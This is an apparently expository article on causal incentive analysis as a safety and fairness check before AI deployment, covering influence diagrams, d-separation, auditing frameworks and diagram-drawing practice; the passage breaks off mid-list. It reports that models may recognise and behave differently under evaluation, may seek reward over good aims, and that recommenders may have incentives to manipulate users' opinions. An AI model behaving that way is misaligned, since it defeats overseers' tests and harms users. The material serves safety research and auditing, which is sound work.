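# Causal incentive analysis as a safety and fairness check before an AI system is deployed

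## Agents, objectives and causal diagrams

Causal incentive analysis is a method for predicting how an AI system would behave if it pursued its objective as well as possible. An analyst draws the system's decision, its objective and the relevant part of its surroundings as a diagram of causes and effects, then uses the arrows to work out what an optimal system would respond to and what it would influence. Researchers have proposed that developers use the method before releasing a system to check, for instance, whether an admissions model has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, or whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users' opinions. Most of the vocabulary comes from statistics and decision analysis, and was in use decades before it was applied to AI.

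"Incentive" has a narrower meaning in this field than in everyday speech. It concerns what an optimal policy would do given its objective, regardless of the system's inner workings. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and it is optimal if no other rule scores higher on average. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, human or machine, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. An onlooker can predict the attempt without knowing how the player thinks, provided the player is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. Such predictions are imperfect, and they depend on the surroundings as much as on the goal. For example, an autopilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, but which altitude is safe differs between a helicopter and an aeroplane.

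Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, mention computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm as other influences on behaviour. An incentive analysis leaves both out. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, argues that this idealisation fits AI systems better than it fits people, because developers train AI systems on objectives they can write as a formula, while a formula describes human motives loosely at best.

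### Two imaginary systems

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work through two examples, one about fairness and one about safety.

In the fairness example, a university uses a model to predict the grades that applicants would earn, and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions, and it does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of gender or race. Among these imaginary students, race affects which high school a person attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade:

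race → high school → education → grade

The model receives two inputs, high school and gender. Its accuracy depends on both the predicted grade and the actual grade. By assumption, gender has no effect on education or grades, so it is irrelevant to the model's task. Race is not an input, but it affects which high school a student attends.

The safety example is a content recommender, which picks posts for a user and whose designers train it to maximise clicks:

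posts → user opinion → clicks

A second arrow runs from posts to clicks, because some posts attract clicks whatever the user thinks. In the fuller version, the user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to pick a post. The original opinions also affect the opinions the user ends up with. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

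### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Statistics about past students or past clicks are not enough to determine what either system has reason to do, because a correlation does not show what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. Carey illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90 per cent of the time with the sprinkler on and 10 per cent of the time with it off. Anyone who sees healthy grass can infer a 90 per cent chance that the sprinkler is on. But if a gardener transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, the chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 50 per cent. Turning the sprinkler on does give a 90 per cent chance of healthy grass. The observed frequencies fit an arrow in either direction equally well, so predicting the effects of both interventions requires outside knowledge that water affects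 grass and that grass does not affect sprinklers.

Answering a counterfactual question, such as whether a healthy lawn would have been healthy with the sprinkler off, requires still more information. Even complete knowledge of what every intervention does may not be enough, as an adaptation of the same example shows (the figures are illustrative). Suppose two towns differ only in the mechanism that links water to grass. In the first, 90 per cent of lawns thrive only if watered and 10 per cent thrive only if left dry. In the second, 80 per cent thrive only if watered, 10 per cent thrive regardless and 10 per cent never do. In both towns, 90 per cent of lawns are healthy if watered and 10 per cent if left dry. Yet if half the sprinklers are on, the share of healthy lawns that would also have been healthy with the sprinkler off is 10 per cent in the first town and 20 per cent in the second.

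A structural causal model spells out the mechanism. It has four parts:

- endogenous variables, which the model explains;
- exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which fixes its value from the values of its direct causes (its "parents" in the diagram) and of its own exogenous variable;
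- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness sits in the exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, everything else follows by calculation, and the functions may not form a loop. For the recommender, with $D$ for the posts, $O$ for the user's opinion, $U$ for clicks and $\mathcal{E}$ for the exogenous variables, the functions are

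$$O = f^O(D, \mathcal{E}^O), \qquad U = f^U(D, O, \mathcal{E}^U).$$

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$ in Pearl's notation, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The variables with arrows into $X$ no longer affect it, but $X$ can still affect the variables its own arrows point to. A subscript denotes a variable's value under an intervention, so $O_d$ is the opinion that the user would hold if somebody fixed the posts at $d$. A "soft" intervention replaces the function for $X$ with another function instead of a constant.

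An analyst often wants to isolate a single route from cause to effect. The recommender's posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinion, and the nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ expresses the effect that runs through opinion. It is the number of clicks from a user who sees the posts the recommender did choose but holds the opinion that the posts $d$ would have produced. For one setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, its value is $U_o(\varepsilon)$, the number of clicks with the opinion held at $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. Carey and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a lecturer may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the result students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would be if the lecture were online.

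Some statisticians distrust quantities of this sort because they combine two incompatible settings of the same variable. Carey acknowledges that estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. The objection is strongest when an auditor wants to measure the size of an effect. A test based only on which arrows exist needs no such estimate, but any doubts about the definition still apply.

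### Adding a decision and an objective

Influence diagrams add an agent to the graph by dividing its nodes into three kinds. A decision node, which Everitt and colleagues draw as a rectangle, represents what the system chooses. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents what the developers optimise the system for. Every other variable is a structure node, called a "chance node" in older work.

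| Kind of node | Grade predictor | Content recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | predicted grade | posts to show |
| Utility | accuracy | clicks |
| Structure | race, gender, high school, education, grade | original opinions, model of opinions, influenced opinions |

An arrow into a decision is an information link. Unlike the other arrows, it shows what the system observes when it decides. The grade predictor has two information links, from high school and gender. Any variable with an information link into a decision is an observation.

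In a *causal* influence diagram, every arrow follows the real direction of cause and effect, and the graph has no cycles. Decision analysts had usually required causal arrows only downstream of the decision, which is enough for choosing well but not for incentive analysis. The 2021 paper shows this with pairs of diagrams that give the same joint probabilities for all variables under every policy but imply different incentives. In one pair, the variable $X$ affects the utility, but only one diagram has an arrow from $X$ to the utility, and only that diagram correctly shows whether an agent would gain by controlling $X$. An analyst therefore cannot validate a diagram merely by checking that it reproduces the data.

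The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model adds the functions that determine every variable except the decision, and the probabilities of the exogenous variables. It leaves out the decision's function because a policy supplies it. A policy $\pi$ maps the observations and an exogenous variable, which lets the system randomise, to a decision. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals mean the same as in the sprinkler example.

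Each policy has an expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the probability-weighted average of the sum of all utility nodes. An optimal policy maximizes this value. For the grade predictor, an optimal policy achieves the highest average accuracy possible using high school and gender.

The theory is most complete for diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that one decision is adequate for supervised learning, where a model maps inputs to predictions, and for contextual bandits, where a system picks one option at a time and receives a reward. A single decision can also represent the choice of a whole policy in a task with many steps, but the diagram then no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to.

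### Which observations are useful

An optimal system may receive information it has no use for. The method identifies such information from the arrows alone using d-separation, a rule for deciding whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known. The rule examines every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and breaks each into segments of three nodes.

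The segment high school → education → grade is a chain. A student's high school helps to predict the grade, but it adds nothing if we already know what education the student received, because knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks it.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading the forecast. The weather affects both the forecast and the greenness of the grass (forecast ← weather → greenness), so the forecast is informative about the grass. If Mr Jones already knew the weather, the forecast would not help him further, because a fork, like a chain, is open only while the middle variable is unknown.

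In a collider, by contrast, knowing the middle variable or one of its consequences opens the path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that a burglar or a small earthquake can set off: burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so news of one is ordinarily no evidence about the other. Once the alarm has gone off, though, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The same is true if we know about the alarm only through a phone call from the security company.

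A set of known variables $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if it blocks every path between them. $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, then in every model with that graph, $X$ carries no information about $Y$ beyond what $Z$ provides. Otherwise, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$ in almost all models with that graph.

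The application to decisions is direct. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if, given the decision and all the other observations, it is d-separated from every utility node that the decision can affect:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision. An observation that fails this condition is requisite, which means only that we cannot conclude from the diagram that it is useless.

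In the grade example, two paths connect gender to accuracy. Knowing the predicted grade blocks the first, gender → predicted grade → accuracy. The second is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but high school is also known and blocks the path at the next step. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite because the predictor observes nothing after the starting point on the path high school → education → grade → accuracy.

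In larger diagrams, it is easier to use a procedure that Everitt and colleagues set out in 2019. The analyst marks the decision and every observation except the one being tested, then starts at a utility node that the decision can affect and traces a path backwards along the arrows. The path cannot pass backwards through a marked node. At any unmarked node, it may switch to following the arrows forwards. If it reaches a marked node while going forwards, it must switch to going backwards again. The observation is requisite if any such path reaches it.

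An observation can be useless even if it is correlated with the outcome. The 2019 paper describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The estimate is correlated with the person's physical activity, which the system needs to know about, but it adds no information beyond the step count.

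Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations leaves the minimal reduction of the diagram. For the grade predictor, the link from gender disappears and the link from high school stays, so there is still a directed path from race, through high school, to the predicted grade. The recommender's diagram loses no links. The deletion is safe because every single-decision model has at least one optimal policy that ignores all nonrequisite observations. Any optimal policy can be changed to act as if these observations always had one particular value, and it will still be optimal. For example, a predictor that sometimes used gender to break a tie between two equally good predictions could treat every applicant as it treats women and lose no accuracy. But the tie-breaking predictor was also optimal, so an optimal policy may still use nonrequisite observations, which is why several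 of the definitions in the theory refer to what *all* optimal policies do.

### Models that have an incentive, diagrams that admit one

One causal diagram can fit many models. The arrow from high school to education is compatible with schools of very unequal quality, or with schools so alike that the choice makes no difference. If the schools are unequal, the predictor may have to use high school to reach its best accuracy, and its predictions will then react to anything that changes which school a student attends, including race. If the schools are identical, an optimal predictor can ignore high school and everything that influences it. Only the first model *has* an incentive to react to race, but the diagram *admits* the incentive because at least one model that fits it has the incentive.

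A negative verdict is much stronger than a positive one. If a diagram does not admit an incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce it, so the analyst can rule it out without collecting any numbers, provided the arrows are right. If the diagram does admit the incentive, the actual system may or may not have it. The arrows also don't show how strong the incentive would be, because graphical analysis gives only a yes or a no, as Everitt and colleagues note.

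Researchers judge a graphical test by whether it is sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model that fits the diagram. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so. A cruder test for the grade predictor would flag every variable with a directed path into the decision. This test would be sound, because a decision cannot respond to something that has no causal route to it. But it would be incomplete, because it would flag gender along with race even though the diagram's minimal reduction shows that an optimal predictor need not respond to gender.

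Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. Proving completeness requires building, for each diagram the test fails to clear, a model that fits the diagram and has the incentive. The known facts about d-separation are not enough for this, because an observation can be correlated with the utility without changing the best utility the agent can reach. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof for useful observations in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found it faulty. To their knowledge, their own 2021 proof was the first correct one developed, though two other groups reached the result independently after an early version went online.

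### Origins

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, defined the value of information in 1966, and he and his colleagues developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people think through difficult choices. Shachter, who devised several of the later algorithms, credits the diagrams with making it easier to communicate with decision-makers. Their influence elsewhere was initially mild, which Pearl (2005), in *Influence diagrams*, attributes to a lack of formal underpinning. Judea Pearl's own work had meanwhile produced the theory of causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined the two traditions in what he called functional influence diagrams, the informal ancestor of the structural causal influence model. This was one of several options, and Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, now prefers a representation with separate nodes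 to indicate interventions. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, considers Dawid's general approach compatible in many respects with the familiar causal graphs. The application to AI began in 2019, when Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg at DeepMind published graphical tests for what an agent would gain by observing or controlling. Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg objected in 2020 that these concepts overstated an agent's incentives because they covered things the agent had no means of bringing about. For example, a chess program would always count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. They proposed narrower concepts tied to what a decision can actually affect or respond to, and the 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg combined both sets of results. Howard's diagrams were meant to help the person making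 the decision, whereas the 2021 paper used them to predict what a machine-learning system would do once its developers had trained it on a given objective.

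## Where the check fits before deployment

Developers can make this kind of prediction before they train a system, because it requires only the objective, the inputs and a causal model of the surroundings. They settle most of these during design, so incentive analysis is a natural candidate for an early safety check. The proposals to use it as one are few and brief.

### Who has proposed it

Everitt and colleagues offered their graphical criteria to help evaluate the safety and fairness of AI systems. The literature on auditing addresses who should run the tests and when. In the main proposal there, Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues set out what auditors of advanced AI should examine. Apollo Research, based in London, audits such systems for dangerous capabilities and for goals their developers did not intend.

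Carey accurately cites the framework by Sharkey and colleagues as a proposal to use incentive concepts in safety auditing, but the proposal is only half a sentence long. Sharkey and colleagues want every training design to undergo a risk assessment before training starts, which "may employ approaches such as incentive analysis", with a reference to the 2021 paper. They do not explain how to carry out the analysis or what result should stop a training run. Their closing list of research topics includes a theory of how to align AI systems' "goals and incentives" with human values, which they hope might eventually give auditors something to measure against. Everywhere else in the framework, "incentives" refers to those of people and organisations, such as a company's interest in profit.

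A companion post, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, adds that auditors "could potentially perform incentive analyses" to judge how a system's tendencies might change during training. Neither text extends the idea to fairness, which Everitt and colleagues also had in mind. Sharkey and colleagues concentrate on extreme risks and explicitly set bias aside. Carey also mentions two proposals, from 2022 and 2023, to use incentive concepts to describe and measure manipulation.

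### The audit chain is not an influence diagram

The "causal framework" in Apollo's title is a different thing from a causal influence diagram. Sharkey and colleagues start with an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards through whatever produced them. The effects come from the system's behaviour, and the behaviour depends on nine determinants:

- the affordances available to the system, meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access;
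- its capabilities and its propensities (what it can do and what it tends to do);
- its internal mechanisms;
- the learning process that formed them;
- the computing power and data that went into training;
- security;
- the plan for deployment;
- the design of the training run;
- the institutions that govern all of this.

They match these with five kinds of audit.

| Audit | What auditors examine |
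|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | behaviour, capabilities, propensities, internal mechanisms, what the system has learned |
| Training design audit | computing power, training data, design of the training run |
| Deployment audit | who gets access, when, and to what |
| Security audit | protection against theft, misuse and a system copying itself out |
| Governance audit | the institutions that develop, regulate and audit AI |

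The chain is a map of places where an auditor might look. It has no decision or utility nodes, and nobody could apply d-separation to it. A causal influence diagram describes one system's decision problem. An auditor who followed the framework would draw one while examining just one of those places, the design of the training run.

### Before training, before release, and after a change

Sharkey and colleagues mention incentive analysis only for the period before training, but the same analysis can run later. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, divide the oversight of automated decisions such as credit scoring into three periods: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. The middle period has no counterpart when people make the decisions, because a loan officer's policy does not exist in a form that anyone could inspect in advance. Sharkey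 and colleagues add another occasion for scrutiny, which is any proposal to change a system's affordances. The ingredients of an influence diagram differ from one occasion to the next:

| Occasion | Objective | Observations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | the reward or loss that the developers plan to use | planned inputs | assumptions about what the outputs will affect, in training and in use |
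| After training, before release | the reward or loss that they did use | actual inputs, including standing instructions and searchable databases | planned users and tools, plus data on how strongly variables affect one another |
| New access or tools | usually unchanged | any new source of information | any new route from the outputs to the world |

The check is most useful before training. Carey considers the graphical criteria ideal when experts know which variables affect which but cannot quantify the effects. He expects this to be common at the design stage because many of the arrows in the causal diagram follow from the developers' own choices. One such choice is between offline training, on a fixed set of data, and online training, on data that the system generates as it acts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an offline system's outputs affect almost nothing in the world while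 it trains, whereas a chatbot that learns from live conversations is already influencing people. An evaluator needs to know which training method will be used, because a system can learn from its influence on users only if the training data reflect that influence.

The usual alternative at this stage is a rule about inputs. Gillis and colleagues describe rules that apply before training as rigid because they cannot account for the resulting model. Their standard example is a ban on using protected characteristics. The grade predictor would comply with a ban on race, since race is not one of its inputs, but an incentive check would still flag race because of the causal path through high school. The check can therefore be more discerning than an input rule without needing more data.

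Causal incentive analysis can't replace an inspection of the finished model. Gillis and colleagues argue that the period between training and deployment is valuable because a regulator can judge a lender's actual policy before it harms anyone. For example, a regulator could test how a lending model would perform in a bad economy. If the regulator waited to see how many borrowers defaulted, it might punish the lender for bad luck. But such a review can be expensive, since it may require the training data and an evaluation of a very complex process.

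Once the model exists, an evaluator can also check the diagram against the whole system that the developers built. Sharkey and colleagues include as part of it the standing instructions that precede each user's request and any database that the system consults before it answers, because both can change what it can do. In an influence diagram, such a database is an observation, and a diagram from the design stage may lack it. Carey notes that with abundant experimental data, an analyst might calculate directly whether a system treats people fairly, which could make the graphical test unnecessary.

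New access can undo an earlier pass even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose (as an illustration) that the university starts to share predicted grades with tutors, who then give more help to the students with the best predictions. The diagram gains a path that did not exist before:

predicted grade → tutoring → grade

Previously, the predictor could become more accurate only by anticipating grades better. Now its predictions affect the grades, so an earlier finding that it could not influence students no longer holds, even though its objective and model have not changed.

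The evaluator also has to consider what a system could gain access to through its tools. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its present affordances from what it can do by using them to obtain others. Their example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator. A diagram with only an arrow from the model to its browser would leave out most of what the browser makes possible.

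*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on one assessment before release. Companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change how they use them, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, treat the finding as void once an assumption fails, and conduct fresh reviews after major releases and serious incidents. An influence diagram suits this approach because every arrow the analyst leaves out is an assumption that somebody can monitor. For the grade predictor, one such assumption would be that nobody who teaches the students sees the predictions.

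### What the evaluator must obtain

An outsider can't work out the objective of a commercial system by using it. To draw the diagram, the evaluator needs the developers to disclose:

- every term in the reward or loss, for each phase of training;
- a complete list of what the system observes when it decides;
- an account of where its outputs go, during training as well as afterwards.

Few evaluators get this much access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarises what different auditors can typically see. Internal teams can see the model and its training process. Trusted third parties usually get partial access, such as documentation and evaluation protocols, and regulators get partial or full access. Academic researchers, civil society groups and users can usually observe only inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues report that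 most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When companies share more, they usually do so under one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. For now, an outside incentive check would therefore rely largely on the company's own description of its objective, which is a serious weakness because the method derives everything from that objective. If the company leaves out one term of the reward, the evaluator's verdicts apply to a different system from the one the company will deploy.

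### Comparison with behavioural testing

Most checks before release are behavioural, meaning that testers give the system a set of inputs and examine its outputs. The testers need a working system and well-chosen test situations, but they don't need the system's objective, its training records or a theory of how its surroundings work. Researchers with no special access can therefore run behavioural tests on a released product, but they can run an incentive check only if the company has published the system's objective.

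Sharkey and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can show that a system is capable of something but can't conclusively show that it is not. Propensities are even harder to test. A single example is enough to establish a dangerous capability, but to establish how a system tends to behave, testers need a representative sample from an enormous range of possible situations. An incentive check doesn't sample situations, so when it rules out an incentive, the result also covers situations that no tester thought of, provided the diagram is right.

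The check rules out a reason for the behaviour, but the behaviour may occur anyway. For example, a trained grade predictor might react to gender, even though gender doesn't help it predict grades, because it picked up a chance pattern in the data. A tester could detect this by changing the gender on a thousand applications and comparing the predictions. The same test would not work for race, which is not on the application, because the tester would have to know which school each applicant would have attended if they had been of another race. The diagram shows that race can affect the prediction through high school without requiring that information.

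An incentive check misses problems that don't stem from the objective, such as software faults, incompetence or a user with bad intentions. It also doesn't show whether the system can act on its incentives. Carey makes a similar point about explanations, noting that a system may be unable to share the reasons for its decisions even if it would benefit from doing so.

Behavioural tests before release tend to miss effects that take time or real users to appear. Vadlamani and colleagues list several: the data change, people adapt to the system's outputs, new uses emerge, and feedback between people and the system amplifies biases. A recommender that gradually shifts its users' opinions could pass every test that lasts an afternoon. An analyst can see the path from posts through opinions to clicks in a causal diagram before the recommender has any users.

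Tests can also mislead if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent. For AI, Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model made by Anthropic, often knew when it was being evaluated for alignment. In July 2026, Apollo reported that visible misbehaviour was declining in the most advanced models, but also that the reinforcement learning used in production made models more inclined to seek reward. Good behaviour in a test could therefore mean that a model has good aims, or that it has become better at doing what it thinks the grader wants. An incentive check doesn't rely on the system's behaviour, so it avoids this problem but can't tell the two kinds of model apart.

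The methods work best together because a flagged incentive gives testers a specific hypothesis. For the recommender, they would know to track the same users' opinions for months, as well as checking individual posts.

### Uptake

As of June 2024, Carey counted "only a handful" of works that had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. One applied a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive to large language models. Another used a modified training objective in a toy model to make a recommender change its users' preferences less often. Neither was a check on a product awaiting release. Programmers can try the method with an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, which dates from 2021. Carey calls the application of the theory to safe AI design a partial success so far, and suggests that one obstacle is the amount of causal knowledge the method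 requires.

Sharkey and colleagues placed incentive analysis within outside assessments of training, which have also been slow to develop. In July 2026, Apollo Research was still arguing that third-party assessments of training runs should become a standard part of safety work on the most advanced models.

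## Drawing the diagram of a system

Once the developers have disclosed the objective, the inputs and where the outputs go, the evaluator has to turn these facts into a diagram. The theory papers mostly present finished diagrams, but their definitions imply an order of work:

1. Choose the decision to analyse.
2. Enter the objective that the developers train the system on.
3. List what the system observes when it decides.
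4. Add any sensitive or vulnerable variables, whether or not the system observes them, and any shared causes.
5. Draw an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another.
6. Record the source of each arrow.

### The decision and the objective

The decision node stands for the output that training adjusts, such as the predicted grade. The university chooses whom to admit after the prediction, so the diagram either shows that choice as a structure node or leaves it out.

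The utility node must hold the training objective, so the recommender's is clicks and not "user satisfaction". Small details of the scoring can matter. Suppose (as an illustration) that the university trains its predictor on live admissions and only learns the grades of students it admits. The predictor loses one point for each mark of error on an admitted student, and nothing on a rejected one. The diagram then needs a path that the phrase "maximise accuracy" would not suggest:

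predicted grade → admission → score

If the predictor would miss an applicant's grade by 10 marks on average, it can raise its expected score from −10 to 0 by predicting a grade so low that the university rejects the applicant.

By convention, no arrows leave a utility node. If clicks also influence which posts people write next, the analyst can make clicks a structure node and attach a utility node that copies its value.

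It isn't always obvious which part of a system to treat as the agent. Carey discusses a program that uses Q-learning, which means that it learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. The natural way to draw it has the reward as the utility:

action → next situation → reward

This program could gain by shaping the situation it will face next. But an analyst could treat only the action-picking step as the agent. That agent's utility would be the estimate, which depends directly on the present situation and the action. The next situation doesn't affect the estimate, so the diagram no longer shows an incentive to influence it. The program itself is unchanged, and Carey warns that its influence on the next situation could be just as harmful. Adding the estimate to the diagram as a second decision, with its own goal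 of being accurate, doesn't restore the incentive. For a safety check, it is therefore prudent to draw the whole system that training optimises, not just one component.

### Observed and unobserved variables

Some variables that matter to a decision are hidden from the decision-maker, and some that the decision-maker can see don't matter. Carey and colleagues show this by extending their example of the lecturer who may put a lecture online. Attendance depends on how many students are ill and how many graduate students are in the class, but the lecturer knows only the number of graduate students. The diagram therefore has an arrow from illness to attendance but none from illness to the decision. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, which have no bearing on the lecture, so the reviews have an arrow to the decision but none to attendance.

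The list of observations has to be exact. Leaving out a real input can obviously hide a problem, but so can listing an input that the system never receives. Suppose an admissions test measures knowledge of the subject, but race also affects the score because some groups have less access to coaching:

race → test score ← knowledge → grade

A predictor whose only input is the test score can use it to improve its predictions, so those predictions may respond to race. If the analyst wrongly lists a direct measure of knowledge as another input, the test score becomes a nonrequisite observation because it adds no useful information. The analyst would then delete the link from the test score to the prediction and miss the possible influence of race.

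Sensitive variables belong in the diagram even if the system never observes them, since the tests can only be applied to variables in the diagram. Race is not an input to the grade predictor, so an analyst who drew only the inputs and the objective could not test for it. Everitt and colleagues note that a system can effectively gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations with its inputs, so it is worth asking what else each input reveals about a person. Variables that the system might harm also belong in the diagram, even if the system cannot observe them. For example, the recommender has no direct access to its users' influenced opinions, but those opinions are the designers' main worry.

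The diagram also needs every common cause of two variables already in it, because the exogenous variables must be independent of one another. Suppose family income affects both the high school a student attends and, through private tutoring, the student's grade. If the predictor observes both high school and education, a diagram without income would suggest that high school adds no information about the grade once education is known. Including income adds another path (high school ← income → grade), so high school may still be informative.

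### Arrows and their sources

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first could change the second while every other variable in the diagram stays fixed. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the admissions diagram, high school has no arrow to grade because it affects grade only through education. If the analyst left education out, the diagram would need an arrow from high school to grade.

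The arrows in the diagram cannot form a loop, although many real processes do. For example, a user's opinions affect which posts the recommender chooses, and the posts affect the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues avoid a loop by drawing the opinions twice, as original opinions before the post and influenced opinions after it.

A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow. Drawing posts → influenced opinions leaves open how large the effect is, and even whether a particular user shows any effect. Leaving it out asserts that no user's opinions would ever change because of a post. The record of sources should therefore cover the missing arrows as well. For the recommender, it might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

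| Arrow | Source | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| model of opinions → posts | design choice | the model is an input to the recommender |
| original opinions → model of opinions | design choice | the developers fit the model to each user's past behaviour |
| posts → clicks | data | a trial that assigned posts at random |
| posts → influenced opinions | expert judgement | research on persuasion |
| original opinions → influenced opinions | expert judgement | opinions persist over time |
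| influenced opinions → clicks | data and judgement | surveys matched with click records |
| *none* from original opinions to clicks | expert judgement | only a user's current opinions affect clicks |

Design choices are the most reliable source for the diagram's arrows, because the developers can check them against the code. An outside evaluator should still ask for evidence, since the documentation may be out of date. Expert judgement is the weakest source, but it often supports the arrows that matter most, such as the one from posts to opinions. If an arrow is in doubt, the analyst can run the tests with and without it.

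### Two diagrams that fit the same data

It would be convenient to collect enough records of the system in use and let software find the arrows. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others, from 2019, that it is impossible to infer incentives without causal assumptions. In *Agent Incentives*, one of the pairs of diagrams that fit the same data differs by a single arrow into the utility, and simple formulas make the difference visible. Let the decision $D$ be 0 or 1, and let another variable $W$ copy it. In the true model, both affect the utility:

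$$W = D, \qquad U = W + D.$$

A rival model has no arrow from $W$ to $U$:

$$W = D, \qquad U = 2D.$$

| Situation | Utility if $U = W + D$ | Utility if $U = 2D$ |
|---|---|---|
| the agent chooses $D = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| the agent chooses $D = 1$ | 2 | 2 |
| the agent chooses $D = 1$ and somebody holds $W$ at 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two models make the same predictions for every policy, including policies that choose at random, and the best choice in both is $D = 1$. Their predictions differ only if somebody interferes with $W$. In the true model, half of the agent's utility comes through $W$, so the agent has an incentive to control $W$. In the rival model, $W$ is a side effect that the agent has no reason to care about.

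For the recommender, $D$ could be whether to show a polarising post, $W$ whether the user's opinion hardens, and $U$ the number of clicks. Records of posts, opinions and clicks would fit both models equally well. To choose between them, the evaluator needs an experiment that separates the post from its effect on opinion, perhaps by counting clicks in the first few minutes, before opinions have time to change.

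In another pair from the same paper, one arrow points the wrong way, which affects what the system appears to react to. The grade predictor can serve as an illustration. An analyst who reversed the arrow from race to high school would have:

race ← high school → education

A diagram with the arrow drawn from high school to race, instead of from race to high school, fits any set of student records as well as the correct diagram does, because in both of them race carries no information about education once the high school is known. But in the reversed diagram race has no causal path to the predicted grade, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the predictor has no incentive to react to race. Nobody would make this mistake, because a school can't change a pupil's race. It is easier to make with a user's mood and time spent on a site, since either could cause the other.

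### Systems that make many decisions

The graphical tests are most complete for a single decision, but a recommender may choose hundreds of posts for one user, and an AI agent that books a trip takes dozens of steps. The analyst therefore has to simplify, and each way of simplifying hides something about the system.

The analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. This suits questions about influence, because the diagram includes every effect of the system's behaviour from start to finish. However, it hides which step an incentive belongs to and what the system reacts to along the way. A policy is chosen before the first observation arrives, so the policy node has no information links from later observations, and a test for reactions needs those links.

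Alternatively, the analyst can study one step and fix the policy for the others. Everitt and colleagues mention this method, which Shachter described for later decisions. The observations at the chosen step stay visible, but the result depends on the fixed policies. Suppose the recommender shows one post today and another tomorrow. If tomorrow's policy shows everyone the weather forecast, which people click on regardless of their opinions, the recommender gains nothing tomorrow by changing opinions today. But if tomorrow's policy matches posts to opinions, changing them today may gain it a lot.

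Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and it receives a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If it has set the first dial to 9, it has an incentive to control the position of the second, because only a 9 there will open the lock. If it has set the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

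An incentive at one step can therefore depend on how the agent behaves at the others. Carey distinguishes four cases, according to whether the incentive at a step is present:

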